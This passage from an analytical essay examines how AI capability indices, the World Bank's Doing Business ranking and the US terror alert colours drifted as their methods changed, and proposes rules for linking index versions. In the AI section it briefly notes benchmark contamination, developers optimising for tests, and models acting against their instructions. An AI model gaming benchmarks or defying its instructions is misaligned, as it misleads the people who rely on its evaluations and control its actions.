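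These reasons make sense for a customer choosing a model today, who gains nothing from a test that every candidate passes, but not for someone who wants to know how much models have improved since last year.

Artificial Analysis has rescored older models for at least some versions of its index, and in November 2026 it regraded all models on CritPt. In July, its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that six laboratories had a model above 50, "up from two in early June". MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the scores from 7 June, lists eight. The early June figures differ because Artificial Analysis had rescored the older models under version 4.1 by July, and most of them had dropped below 50.

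At its highest setting, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61 under version 4.0 of the index in lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), and 56 under version 4.1 a few weeks later. The model was the same, so the five-point drop came from changes to the tests and their weights. GPT-5.2's score fell 22 points between versions 3.0 and 4.0.

Joining the leading scores into one line would give this series:

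| Date | Version | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3.0 | GPT-5.2, tied with Gemini 3 Pro | 73 |
| January 2026 | 4.0 | GPT-5.2 | 51 |
| May 2026 | 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 |
| August 2026 | 4.1.1 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 |
| November 2026 | 5 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |

Aigazine reports the 73 for GPT-5.2, and *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) reports the 65 for Fable 5.2. On this line, the best model of November 2026 looks less capable than the best of December 2025, but on the ECI, Fable 5.2 scores 174 and GPT-5.2 about 153. The last step on the line, from Opus 5 to Fable 5.2, is also misleading, because its two points correspond to about 12 on the ECI.

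Subtracting a fixed amount from the old scores would not repair the line, because a model that is strong on the dropped tests loses more than one that is strong on the new ones. After the June rescoring, only one laboratory besides Anthropic still had a model above 50. OpenAI's best model had scored 60.2 and Google's 57.2 before the change, so at least one of them must have lost about seven points or more, while Opus 4.8 lost five.

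Minor releases can also move scores. For version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis replaced the AI models that grade answers and updated one test. It said more robust grading had raised scores slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51 in July and 52 in mid-August, when Willison (2026) quoted its score. Changing human raters causes the same problem, but the company can at least run the new grader on old answers.

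The index does protect its scores from one source of drift. AA-Briefcase ranks models by comparing their work in pairs, so adding a new model could change the ratings of existing ones. Artificial Analysis therefore freezes each rating when the model joins the index and converts it on a fixed scale, with 500 as zero and 2,500 as the maximum. These fixed endpoints avoid the shifts of min-max scaling, although the company reserves the right to move them as models improve.

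### What one number hides

Both indices reduce many skills to one number, so a gain in one skill can hide a loss in another. When Lee compared GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1, Astra scored higher overall (166 to 164) but lower in software engineering (164 to 167). A programmer who relied on the overall score would have picked the weaker model for software engineering.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model. They chose it for simplicity and found that it usually predicts benchmark scores well. The exceptions follow a pattern. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch now publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which addresses much of the problem with using a single number.

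The choice of benchmarks also implicitly weights the index. Ho and colleagues point out that if Epoch split one benchmark into two similar halves, that benchmark's influence would roughly double. The index had 41 benchmarks when Epoch AI wrote its *Overview* and now has 59, including two editions of ARC-AGI and two of OSWorld, a test of computer use.

Contaminated tests are harder to deal with. Epoch AI's index still includes SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. According to Epoch's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. If contamination helps some developers more than others, differences in index scores can reflect memorization rather than capability.

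Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can inflate their scores by optimising for particular benchmarks. In a newer version of its FAQ, it adds that developers of open-weight models seem to do this more aggressively, so the real gap between open and proprietary models may be larger than it appears. Epoch runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards to counter companies that publish only their best results. This reduces selective reporting, but a model may still have seen the questions. Artificial Analysis guards against that better with AutomationBench-AA, whose 657 tasks are private, but the test counts for only 5% of its total score.

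### Capability is not danger

A high score doesn't guarantee good work outside the benchmarks. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's office, and none of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The link between capability and danger is even looser. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it acts against its instructions, but the harm also depends on who has access, what safeguards the developer has added and how well potential victims protect themselves. A company could greatly improve its safeguards without changing its model's ECI. Epoch uses each model's best results, which at least suits the question of what a model could do if someone misused it.

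The general index also barely measures some of the skills that matter most for risk. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, but Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* notes that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch's separate Cyber ECI adds 34 of them and is much closer to what a safety evaluator needs. It can reveal a sudden jump by one model, but it can't show whether models are improving faster at hacking than at other skills over the long term, because Epoch scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

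## Two withdrawn public indices: Doing Business and the US terror alert colours

Doing Business was the World Bank's yearly ranking of countries by how easy their rules made it to run a small or medium-sized company. The Homeland Security Advisory System was a five-colour scale that the United States government used from 2002 to 2011 to announce the level of terrorist threat.

Governments changed their laws to rise in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking, but the Bank revised its questions so often that a country could move many places without any reform. The US terror alert colours kept the same names and definitions for nine years, but most people who heard the level had gone up could do nothing useful in response.

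### How Doing Business turned rules into a rank

The Bank published 17 editions, ending with *Doing Business 2020*. Each edition was named for the following year, so the 2018 edition came out in October 2017. Staff described an imaginary company to lawyers, accountants and officials in each country and asked what the law would require of it. For the tax questions, the company made ceramic flower pots and had 60 employees.

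In *Doing Business*, a review the Bank commissioned from outside economists, Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues (2021) explain how the Bank calculated its scores. The Bank first used min-max scaling to convert each of 41 measures to a score from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). For the time needed to register a company, the best value was half a day and the worst was 100 days, so a country that took 20 days scored 80.4. The Bank then averaged the measures within each of ten areas, such as paying taxes or getting electricity, and averaged the ten areas. Halving the registration time to ten days would raise that country's score on the measure by 10 points, its score for starting a business by 2.5 and its total by 0.25.

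From the 2015 edition, the Bank held the best and worst values constant, so changes in other countries no longer affected a country's score, though they could still affect its rank. Many countries had nearly the same total, so a change of a fraction of a point could move a country several places.

Politicians mostly paid attention to their country's rank. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, ordered faster reforms after a low placing, and Rwanda announced changes to construction permits, electricity connections and customs designed to improve its rank. The Bank relied on the index too. Its evaluators counted 681 lending projects, worth $15.5 billion, that cited Doing Business as a justification or otherwise used its indicators.

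The index may not have measured what companies experienced. Alfaro and colleagues cite a comparison of the index with the World Bank's own surveys of business owners, in which the two estimates of the time needed to start a business were almost uncorrelated across countries. The index relied on experts who described full compliance with the written law, while the owners described what actually happened.

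### Three editions of new questions

Doing Business originally treated almost every rule as a burden. In *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, a post for the Center for Global Development think tank, Sandefur and Wadhwa objected that a country with no government would get the best possible score on almost everything.

The Bank responded to this kind of criticism in the 2015 to 2017 editions. It began to score the quality of building inspections, land records and courts as well as their speed and cost. It also added questions about whether women had the same rights as men, and surveyed a second city in each of 11 large countries. Alfaro and colleagues describe the result as a hybrid that sometimes rewarded what was good for business at society's expense and sometimes tried to balance the interests of both. The phrase "cost of doing business" gradually disappeared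 from the reports.

Whenever the Bank made a major change, it scored the previous year by both the old and the new method. The difference between the two is pure drift, because the country and the year are the same. Morck and Shou (2018), in *On the Integrity of the “Ease of Doing Business” Indicators*, collected these differences. Some of the largest were:

| Area and edition | What the Bank changed | Average country | Chile |
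|---|---|---|---|
| Getting credit, 2015 | Longer checklists on legal rights and credit records | −11.9 | −18.8 |
| Resolving insolvency, 2015 | Added the strength of bankruptcy law | +4.2 | +15.5 |
| Protecting minority investors, 2015 | Added shareholder governance | −1.3 | −6.7 |
| Getting electricity, 2016 | Added reliability and clear prices | −6.7 | −2.5 |
| Registering property, 2016 | Added the quality of land records | −4.7 | −7.2 |
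| Trading across borders, 2016 | Replaced the imaginary shipment | +1.9 | −1.5 |
| Paying taxes, 2017 | Added what happens after filing | −2.5 | −6.5 |
| **Total score, 2015** | | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| **Total score, 2016** | | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| **Total score, 2017** | | −0.3 | −0.7 |

Some scores changed much more than the averages. Kazakhstan's score for trading across borders moved by more than 50 points when the Bank replaced the case it asked about.

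The Bank deserves credit for scoring one year twice, which is a form of linking, but it did so only for the year before each change, so earlier figures still used the old method. Morck and Shou accepted the Bank's reasons for every revision, but complained that many sensible improvements to the parts had together made the whole index less useful.

### Chile's rank under a constant method

In January 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, told the Wall Street Journal that he could not defend the integrity of the process behind the changes. He apologised to Chile, whose rank had fallen under the socialist president Michelle Bachelet, risen under the conservative Sebastián Piñera and fallen again when Bachelet returned.

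Sandefur and Wadhwa recalculated the rankings from 2006 to 2018 with one list of indicators and one group of countries. An editorial in an Indian newspaper, Business Standard's *World Bank needs to restore the credibility of 'ease of doing biz'*, gives the figures for Chile:

| | Published rank | Constant method |
|---|---|---|
| 2006, Bachelet's first term begins | 25 | |
| 2010, Piñera takes over | 49 | 39, the lowest point |
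| 2012 | | 30, the highest point |
| 2014, Bachelet returns | 34 | |
| 2017, her last full year | 55 | |

In *Doing Business*, Romer recalculated the ranking using only the variables available in all five editions from 2014 to 2018. He found that Chile had dropped five places, whereas in the published ranking it had dropped 23 by the 2017 edition and 21 by the 2018 one. Chile's published rank covers a span of 30 places, and its recalculated rank covers a span of nine.

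These ranks use only the shared indicators, so they leave out the courts, land records and building inspections that the Bank had added for good reasons. Chile may well have deserved to be 55th in 2017 on the wider definition, but the published series can't support the claim that doing business there had become much harder.

Romer had also made a more serious suggestion, that political motives might lie behind the changes. He withdrew it within days, writing that he had seen no sign of manipulation, and soon left the Bank. In its first reply, the World Bank (2018) said that it designed its methods with no single country in mind and that "objective data is not subject to political influence". It also promised an outside review of Chile's figures.

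Morck and Shou carried out that review, recalculating the scores of Chile and 12 other economies for the 2015 to 2017 editions from the original questionnaires. They found no manipulation, and found that the new methods had lowered Chile's score by at most 0.4 points more than the average country's in any one edition. These findings clear the Bank of singling out Chile, but they don't explain why its rank fell. If 20 of Chile's close competitors did slightly better than average under the new questions, Chile could lose 20 places even if its own score changed by a typical amount.

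Another post from the Center for Global Development (2018), however, put the largest difference in Romer's figures at around ten places and called that unremarkable for such an imprecise index. The Bank publishes margins of error for its governance indicators, and for a mid-table country like Ecuador the margin covers between 20 and 40 places. The post recommended estimating such margins for Doing Business. This seems right, though it is at least as damaging to the Bank as to Romer. If a gap of ten places means little, the Bank should not have published exact ranks.

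### The Bank's reply and the case of India

Shanta Devarajan, a senior director at the Bank, defended the index in the Center for Global Development's *Wrong Criticisms of Doing Business* (2018). He argued that the Bank had made the changes after wide consultation and had discouraged comparing results from before and after them, which would be "like comparing apples with oranges". On this view, it is not surprising that a different method gives Chile a different rank.

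Devarajan concedes the critics' main technical point. His argument would be a complete answer if the Bank had followed its own advice, but in October 2017 its press office had announced that India "jumps" in the rankings, from 130th to 100th, and Modi was using the figure as proof of his reforms.

India's rise is a harder case than either side allowed. In the Center for Global Development's *A Change in World Bank Methodology (Not Reform) Explains India’s Rise* (2018), Sandefur and Wadhwa kept the new indicators and joined the old and new series where they met. India's credit score for 2014 was 81.25 by the old method and 65 by the new one, so they multiplied all its later credit scores by 1.25. India then rose five places in the 2018 edition instead of 30. (They had first reported seven, until a reader found a mistake in their code.)

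Multiplying is a rough way to join two scales, because a later credit score of 85 would become 106 on a scale that ends at 100. The post's title also overstates the finding. The Bank made no major change of method between the 2017 and 2018 editions, so new questions could not have caused a jump between them. The authors suspected that new countries in the sample had moved India's rank. Devarajan answered that the Bank had added only Somalia in four years, and that it entered in 190th place, too low to affect India's rank.

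A data revision explains part of the jump. After publishing the 2017 edition, the Bank revised its data, which raised India's score for that year from 55.27 to 56.05. In a later post for the Center for Global Development, Sandefur calculated that India would have ranked 123rd on the revised data, not 130th. Seven of the 30 places therefore came from comparing a corrected figure with an uncorrected one.

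The rise is therefore 23 places by the Bank's method and five by the spliced one, although each method applies the same rules to both years. Romer noticed a similar disagreement for Chile, whose rank improved between the last two of his editions by one fixed method and worsened by another. Holding the method constant removes drift, but it can't make a rank precise when dozens of countries have similar scores.

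Morck and Shou advised the Bank to publish a second, stable series beside the main one, much as the managers of the American school survey did. It would have a different name and contain only measures that had never changed, such as the time and cost of each procedure. They also wanted the Bank to cover new concerns by adding new indicators. The Bank had instead added equal treatment of women to three existing areas, recalculating the earlier scores in one and breaking the series in the other two. A separate indicator for women's rights would have left all three intact and been easier to see. Bank staff already had a stable version of the index on their own computers for internal use.

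### The altered data and the closure

Doing Business ended after a scandal in which Bank staff had changed the data of particular countries, in 2017 and 2019, to get the results their superiors wanted. A change of method is different because it applies a new rule to every country, and an outsider who knows the rule can allow for it.

*Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) is an account of what happened by lawyers from WilmerHale, a firm the Bank hired. In October 2017, the draft of the 2018 edition ranked China 85th, down from 78th, at a time when the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked what China's rank would be if staff included Hong Kong's data, and the result was 70th. The Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, rejected that idea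 for political reasons. Staff next considered scoring countries on the better of two cities instead of the average, but this would have lifted China's competitors as well.

A small group then looked for individual data points they could plausibly revise. They changed three, on starting a business, legal rights and paying taxes. China's total rose by nearly one point, enough to return it to 78th. The investigators concluded that pressure from Kim's aides, and from Georgieva and her adviser Simeon Djankov, had led to the changes. They found no evidence that Kim had ordered the changes directly. Georgieva denied asking Djankov to get involved, and he denied having any role, but the investigators found the staff's account more credible.

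In the 2020 edition, staff raised Saudi Arabia's score so that it would overtake Jordan at the top of the list of most improved countries. They also withheld credit for three of Azerbaijan's reforms, which removed the country from the list. Djankov, by then in charge of the department, doubted that the reforms were real.

Djankov learned that a planned change to the indicator on minority investors would lower Azerbaijan's score, and he moved the change forward to the 2020 edition. The change applied to every country, and he maintained that it made the report more accurate. Staff told the investigators that the Bank never announced and applied a change in the same cycle, but nobody could produce a written rule. A revision can be defensible in itself and still be suspect because of who chose its date and what they knew about its effect.

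The 2018 audit doesn't conflict with this, because Morck and Shou checked editions only up to 2017. However, eight months after the Bank had published the altered figures for China, they called manipulation of a single country's figures "exceedingly improbable" given the Bank's internal reviews. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, Romer argues that the affair proved him right to worry about how easily insiders could manipulate the ranks. The affair did justify that worry, but it isn't evidence that anyone had manipulated Chile's rank.

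The Bank also had a financial interest, because it sold governments advice on how to improve their results. Many employees told the investigators that this created a conflict of interest.

The World Bank suspended Doing Business in August 2020, after staff reported the irregularities, and announced its end on 16 September 2021 (World Bank, 2021). Two weeks earlier, Alfaro and colleagues had recommended keeping most of the indicators but dropping the total score and the ranking, which they thought had little analytical basis and invited interference. Reviewers had proposed the same in 2013, but management refused because rankings attracted attention and prompted governments to act.

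### What Business Ready does differently

The World Bank's replacement for Doing Business, Business Ready, began in 2024 with 50 economies. The *B-READY 2024 report* (World Bank, 2024) gives separate scores for regulations, for public services and for how efficiently the two work in practice, and sorts economies into groups. Lawder (2024) reported for Reuters that Hungary, Estonia and Singapore each led in one of the three areas. A single total would have ranked one of them above the other two and given those two a reason to object.

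Business Ready also surveys companies about their experience instead of relying on experts alone, which addresses the gap between written law and practice. It covers ten topics, including labour and market competition.

The series may still not be stable. The second edition covered 101 economies, twice as many as the first, and the World Bank planned to add more in 2026, so any average or rank will depend on which economies are included. The Bank's *General Methodology* also allows for "potentially a set of aggregate scores". If the Bank publishes a total, or a newspaper calculates one from the three categories, countries could start competing for places again.

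*The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, accepts that rankings motivate governments but advises against making global indicators the explicit goals of the Bank's projects. It also recommends updating such indicators at regular, predictable intervals. A fixed timetable would at least have prevented a revision like the one that Djankov brought forward.

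### Five colours, of which the country used two

President George W. Bush created the Homeland Security Advisory System by a directive in March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September. Officials were to set the colour by judging how credible, well corroborated, specific and imminent the intelligence was, and how grave an attack would be. The Department of Homeland Security, which took over the system in 2003, also gave advice to the public for each level:

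| Colour | Official meaning | Some of the advice to citizens | Use for the whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Low risk | Make a family emergency plan, learn first aid | Never |
| Blue | General risk | Replace old emergency supplies, agree on a meeting place | Never |
| Yellow | Significant risk | Watch for suspicious activity, plan other routes to work | About 97% of the time |
| Orange | High risk | Take care when travelling, expect delays and searches | Five times, for 93 days in all |
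| Red | Severe risk | Follow officials' instructions, be ready to shelter or leave | Never |

The alert level changed 16 times. Ten of those changes were nationwide, with the level rising from yellow to orange and returning five times. The national colour stayed yellow from January 2004 until the system ended more than seven years later. The other six changes applied only to financial firms in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington in 2004, public transport in 2005, and aviation in 2006. Red was used only once, for three days in August 2006, for flights from Britain to the United States.

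The alert level stayed in the upper part of its scale, as the Doomsday Clock did when new threats were added to it, but here the cause was the risk to officials of lowering it. An official who announced green or blue would have had to tell the public that the danger was modest, and would have taken the blame for any attack that followed, whereas leaving the colour at yellow avoided that risk.

Keeping the same five colours didn't make the settings comparable either. The official meanings mostly restated the names, since "high" meant a high risk and "severe" a severe one. The intelligence was secret, so outsiders couldn't check whether orange in September 2002 required as much evidence as orange in December 2003. The Bank published the data behind Doing Business, so critics could recalculate 12 years of rankings, which was impossible for the colours.

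Secrecy also left room for suspicion about motives. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, later wrote that cabinet colleagues had pressed him to raise the level just before the 2004 presidential election. He didn't raise it, and he wrote that he had wondered whether politics was involved.

The advice was harmless and often sensible, but little of it depended on the colour. For example, a family that needed an emergency plan needed it at every level. A change from yellow to orange was a warning to people in Nebraska and Manhattan alike to be more careful, with no indication of what to be careful of. During the orange alert of February 2003, officials suggested keeping duct tape and plastic sheeting to seal a room against a chemical attack, and shoppers emptied the shelves in some towns.

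The 2006 aviation alert followed the discovery of a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives, and officials banned liquids from cabin baggage the same day. Passengers knew what the danger was, whom it affected and what to leave at home without needing the alert colour, which added no information of this kind.

Police forces, airports and federal agencies got more out of the system, because a higher level triggered protective measures they had planned in advance. In 2009 the new secretary, Janet Napolitano, appointed a task force, led by the former FBI director William Webster and the former White House adviser Frances Townsend, to review the system. The task force found that it worked reasonably well for these institutions but poorly for the public, who were indifferent to it at best and distrustful at worst. Its members disagreed about keeping the colours but agreed that there should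 be fewer levels, that warnings should be aimed at the regions or industries in danger, and that the level should fall by default once a threat had passed.

### Warnings with an expiry date

Napolitano abolished the colours in April 2011 and introduced the National Terrorism Advisory System, which has no standing level. When officials have credible information about a threat, they can issue an "elevated" alert, or an "imminent" one if the threat is also specific and impending. As far as secrecy allows, the alert describes the threat, the places or kinds of transport at risk, what the authorities are doing and what people should do.

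Every alert also has an expiry date and lapses unless officials extend it on the basis of new information. This reverses the incentive that had kept the colours high, because officials have to explain why the danger continues instead of having to decide that it is over. Under the old system, the orange level for aviation, which began with one plot in August 2006, was still in force when the system closed in 2011.

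The standard was so strict that by the end of 2015 the department had issued no alerts of either kind, despite the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 and the San Bernardino shooting of December 2015. The attackers in such cases gave no specific warning that officials could have passed on. Readers of the department's website couldn't tell whether the absence of an alert meant that the country was safe or that nobody knew enough to issue one.

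In December 2015 the department therefore added a third product, the bulletin, which describes general trends in terrorism and does not require a specific threat. Bulletins also expire, typically after some months, but for several years the department replaced each one with a similar one. The public again had a more or less permanent warning, though officials now had to give written reasons each time they renewed it.

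## What the cases share, and rules for a comparable and useful index

Most of the indices changed what they measured while keeping their names, and few of their makers went back to rescore old editions:

| Index | Construct | Who sets the figure | What changed | Old editions rescored | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday Clock | Danger of human-made catastrophe | A board, by discussion | New threats | No | None in particular |
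| IMD's AI Safety Clock | Danger from uncontrolled AI | A business school team, by judgement | Definition of midnight, range of evidence | No | None in particular |
| AI Safety Index | Companies' safety conduct | Expert panel, by letter grade | Indicators, panel, companies | No | Public pressure on companies |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | What companies disclose | Researchers, on 100 yes-or-no items | Source of answers, most questions, many companies | No | Public pressure, customers' choice of supplier |
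| SaferAI's ratings | Written safety commitments | Scorers, on weighted criteria | Scale, evidence that counts | No | Public pressure on companies |
| AI Lab Watch | Companies' safety conduct | One author, by weighted scores | Whole scorecard rebuilt, then abandoned | Unclear | Public pressure on companies |
| Companies' own risk levels | Dangerous abilities of a model | Company leaders, from tests and judgement | Definitions, categories | Mostly not | Which safeguards a model needs |
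| Epoch Capabilities Index | General capability | A statistical model | Benchmarks, fitting method | Yes, at every update | Tracking progress |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Ability on current tasks | Weighted average of tests | Tests, weights, graders | For some versions | Which model to buy |
| Doing Business | Burden, and later quality, of business rules | Formula, from expert questionnaires | Questions, cities | One year at each major change | Which laws to reform, which projects to fund |
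| US terror alert colours | Threat of attack | Officials, from secret intelligence | Nothing official | – | Protective measures by police and airports |

### Judgement, itemised scoring and statistical linking

People set the two clocks and the terror alert colours by judgement, without a formula. Nobody can rescore an old setting because nobody recorded how much each threat counted. The Bulletin could ask its Board where the hand would stand if midnight still meant only nuclear war, but the answer would be the present members' view, not that of the 2006 directors.

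Itemised scoring is much easier to check. The Stanford transparency index, SaferAI's ratings and Doing Business all calculate their totals from scores on separate items, so a critic can leave out any new items and recalculate the total. Outsiders recalculated Chile's Doing Business rank this way. The AI Safety Index is only partly itemised, because the institute publishes the evidence for each indicator but each reviewer weighs it privately.

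Epoch AI links benchmarks statistically, so it can add a new one without starting a new series. The method assumes that benchmark scores mostly reflect one underlying ability, which is roughly true because a model that does well on one test usually does well on others. The assumption is much less plausible for safety conduct, because a company can have a whistleblowing policy without protection against theft, or the reverse.

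The figures with the most direct consequences are among the hardest for outsiders to check. AI companies and security officials set their own levels, partly from evidence they kept secret, and they would have borne the cost or blame for choosing the wrong one. The outside scorecards publish far more but don't oblige anyone to act. Doing Business was an exception because outsiders could recalculate it and it guided laws and loans.

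### Why one series can't be both fixed and current

An index that never changes loses its meaning over time, because tests become too easy, new dangers appear and companies learn which answers earn points. Revising the index solves these problems, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones.

The United Nations has had both problems with its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. For 20 years the UN gave the three equal weight. Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, doubts that the designers got the weights right at the first attempt. In 2010 the UN changed how it combined the three, so that strength in one would no longer fully offset weakness in another. The new method may have been better, but it sharply lowered the scores of countries in sub-Saharan Africa even though they had not become less developed.

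According to the OECD, whether an index should keep its weights fixed depends on its purpose. Fixed weights suit tracking how a given set of variables develops, but weights have to change over time if the aim is to define best practice or set priorities. Most AI scorecards try to use a single figure both to encourage current best practice and to show whether companies have improved since the last edition.

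Two parallel series would serve both purposes, as in the American school survey, but they take more work and sometimes disagree. Statisticians who measure inflation accept a compromise. The IMF's *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series* recommends renewing the weights and the basket of goods at least every five years and joining the new series to the old. It also advises statistical offices to warn users that the two parts aren't strictly comparable. The OECD's handbook gives less help with this problem than with most others, and it lists the time dimension among the subjects that later versions should cover more fully.

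### Rules for makers of an index

The makers of an index should write down what it is meant to measure before they choose indicators, and rename it if that changes, because people assume that an index with the same name still measures the same thing. The IMF observes that most users of a consumer price index follow only the overall figure, and may not notice a revision unless the index restarts from a new base year. Renaming an index means giving up a long history and some publicity, and the Bulletin kept the Doomsday Clock's name when it widened the Clock's scope in 2007. Numbering the versions, as Artificial Analysis does, sacrifices less but works only if people quote the version along with the score.

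A core of indicators should stay in every edition, with the same wording and the same standard for passing. When different groups of students take different tests, testers often give both groups an "anchor" test as well. According to *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to software for linking test scores, the anchor separates differences in ability from differences in difficulty. An unchanged core does the same when companies join or leave an index. It has to cover every subject area and be large enough that no single item dominates. Stanford's nine unchanged indicators are too few for that, whereas in a core of 25 each would count for only four points. The drawback is that old questions take up space and companies get used to them.

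When the rules change, the makers should score one period under both the old and new rules to isolate the effect of the change. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 11* (2026) lists the equivalent for tests as the "single group" design, in which the same people take both versions. The World Bank followed this rule at each major change to Doing Business, but the Stanford team and SaferAI did not. Scoring twice nearly doubles the work for one edition, but the makers should still do it for every company, because new rules can affect some companies more than others.

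Outsiders need the score on every item and a change log with the date of each revision, the reason for it and who approved it. SaferAI publishes its weights and reasons, while the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. Confidentiality may make reviewers more candid, and companies also learn from detailed item scores how to write for the index, as IBM did. Dates and names in the change log would expose a conveniently timed revision like the one that lowered Azerbaijan's score in Doing Business.

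Index makers should also publish a margin of uncertainty and test whether the ranking holds under other reasonable weights. The OECD recommends varying the indicators, the scaling, the weights and the method of combining them, then showing the range of results. Suppose a hypothetical index gives company A 70 for governance and 40 for security, and company B 50 and 56. With equal weights, A leads by 55 to 53. If governance has weight w and security has the rest, A's total is 40 + 30w and B's is 56 − 6w. A therefore leads only if w is above 16/36, or about 44%, and B ranks higher for a reader who cares mostly about stolen models.

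The Doing Business rankings would have looked much less exact with margins of error. Ravallion reports a statistical analysis by Høyland, Moene and Willumsen in which Georgia, ranked 18th, could plausibly have belonged anywhere from 11th to 59th. The analysis could separate the best countries from the worst, but it could not separate most of the countries in between. Ravallion also notes that publishing this uncertainty may reduce public interest in the ranking.

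How precise an index has to be depends on what people do with it. Index makers often answer doubts about weights by showing that two versions of an index are highly correlated, but this can be falsely reassuring when small differences in the index have large effects. The World Bank distributes cheap loans and grants using an index of countries' policies that gives governance a heavy weight. The index has a correlation of 0.96 with an equally weighted version. Yet Ravallion estimates that, compared with equal weights, the actual ones raise the allocations of 16 of the 77 countries by at least 20% and lower those of 15 others by at least 20%. The allocation formula is very sensitive to the index, with an elasticity of five, so a country whose index rises by 4% gets about 22% more (1.04⁵ = 1.217).

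An index should score what a company does separately from what it discloses. If an index treats undisclosed practices as absent, a company with six confirmed practices out of ten, one confirmed absence and three unknowns scores 60%. If the company then proves that it already had two of the three unknown practices, its score rises to 80% although its conduct hasn't changed. An index can avoid this by publishing a range, which would start at 60–90% and narrow to 80–90%. The new range lies within the old one, so readers have no reason to infer that the company has become safer. Ranges are harder to put in a headline, and a secretive company's range may be too wide to be useful. The Stanford index avoids the problem by measuring only disclosure, while the AI Safety Index mixes conduct and disclosure.

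The last rule is to attach an action to each level, so that people know what to do when the level changes. OpenAI's risk levels have actions attached, unlike the Doomsday Clock's settings. But a burdensome action gives whoever sets the level a reason not to announce it, as Anthropic argued about its own pause commitment. Having an outside body confirm the level would reduce this temptation, but that body would need access to the evidence, which companies have only begun to grant.

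### How to link two versions

Educational testers have studied linking most closely. Kolen (1988), in *Linking and Equating I CTT Methods*, explains that comparing two students' raw scores is unfair if one took an easier form of the test, so testers adjust the scores for difficulty, which is called equating. Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010), in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating*, call equating essential for any testing programme that keeps producing new editions of a test and expects the scores to keep their meaning.

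Suppose that an index gives a company 60 under the old rules and 40 under the new ones for the same year, and that the company scores 44 under the new rules a year later. There are several ways to estimate what the old rules would have given:

| What stays constant | Calculation | Later score on the old scale |
|---|---|---|
| The ratio of old to new scores | 44 × (60 ÷ 40) | 66 |
| The difference between old and new scores | 44 + (60 − 40) | 64 |
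| The ratio of the shortfalls from 100 | 100 − 56 × (40 ÷ 60) | 62.7 |

The ratio preserves the percentage change, since 66 is 10% more than 60 just as 44 is 10% more than 40. The difference preserves the change of four points. If O₀ and N₀ are the old and new scores in the shared year and N is the later new score, the gap between the two answers is

ratio answer − difference answer = (N − N₀)(O₀ ÷ N₀ − 1)

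Here it is 4 × 0.5, or two points. The answers agree in the shared year and differ more as the company's score moves further from its value in that year. If the company later scored 80 under the new rules, the difference method would give 100, the ratio method an impossible 120, and the shortfall method 86.7.

The right method depends on how the makers changed the items. Suppose they replaced 20 easy items, which the company always passes, with 20 that it always fails. The company passes 40 of the 80 unchanged items in the first year and 44 in the second. The old rules would have given 60 and then 64, so the difference method is right. If the makers instead tightened every standard so that one pass in three became a failure, a new score of 44 would correspond to an old score of 66, because two thirds of 66 is 44. A real revision usually mixes such changes, and readers need item-level scores,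 not just the two totals, to see the mixture.

The ratio method also needs a scale with a true zero. The OECD illustrates this with temperatures in two countries. Country A warms from 35°C to 35.9°C and country B from 39°C to 40°C, so A's temperature as a share of B's rises from 89.74% to 89.75%. In Fahrenheit, the same share falls from 92.95% to 92.90%. The direction changes because zero is an arbitrary point on both scales. The Epoch Capabilities Index also has an arbitrary zero, so the difference between two of its scores is meaningful but their ratio is not. Letter grades and clock settings reliably show only order, so neither the ratio nor the difference method is justified for them.

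A shared year doesn't always justify a link either. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a critical note on the theory of equating, lists five conditions that testers have set:

- Both tests measure the same construct.
- They are equally reliable.
- The conversion works in both directions.
- A person would get the same result from either test.
- The conversion is the same for every population.

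The ratio and difference methods can both be reversed, since 66 × (40 ÷ 60) and 64 − 20 both equal 44. An index of nuclear war risk that later adds climate change fails the first condition, regardless of the arithmetic used.

AI scorecards would often fail the last requirement, that the link between old and new scores be the same across populations. *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) points out that this link may vary when two tests can't be equated. Suppose that a second company scored 60 under the old rules and 55 under the new ones. The average difference between old and new scores for the two companies is then 12.5 points. Adding 12.5 to the first company's later score of 44 gives 56.5, an apparent fall from 60, although its score under the new rules had risen from 40. If the second company stays at 55, it appears to rise from 60 to 67.5.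 In Doing Business, the new insolvency questions raised Chile's score by 11 points more than the average country's, so an average adjustment would have been wrong by that much for Chile.

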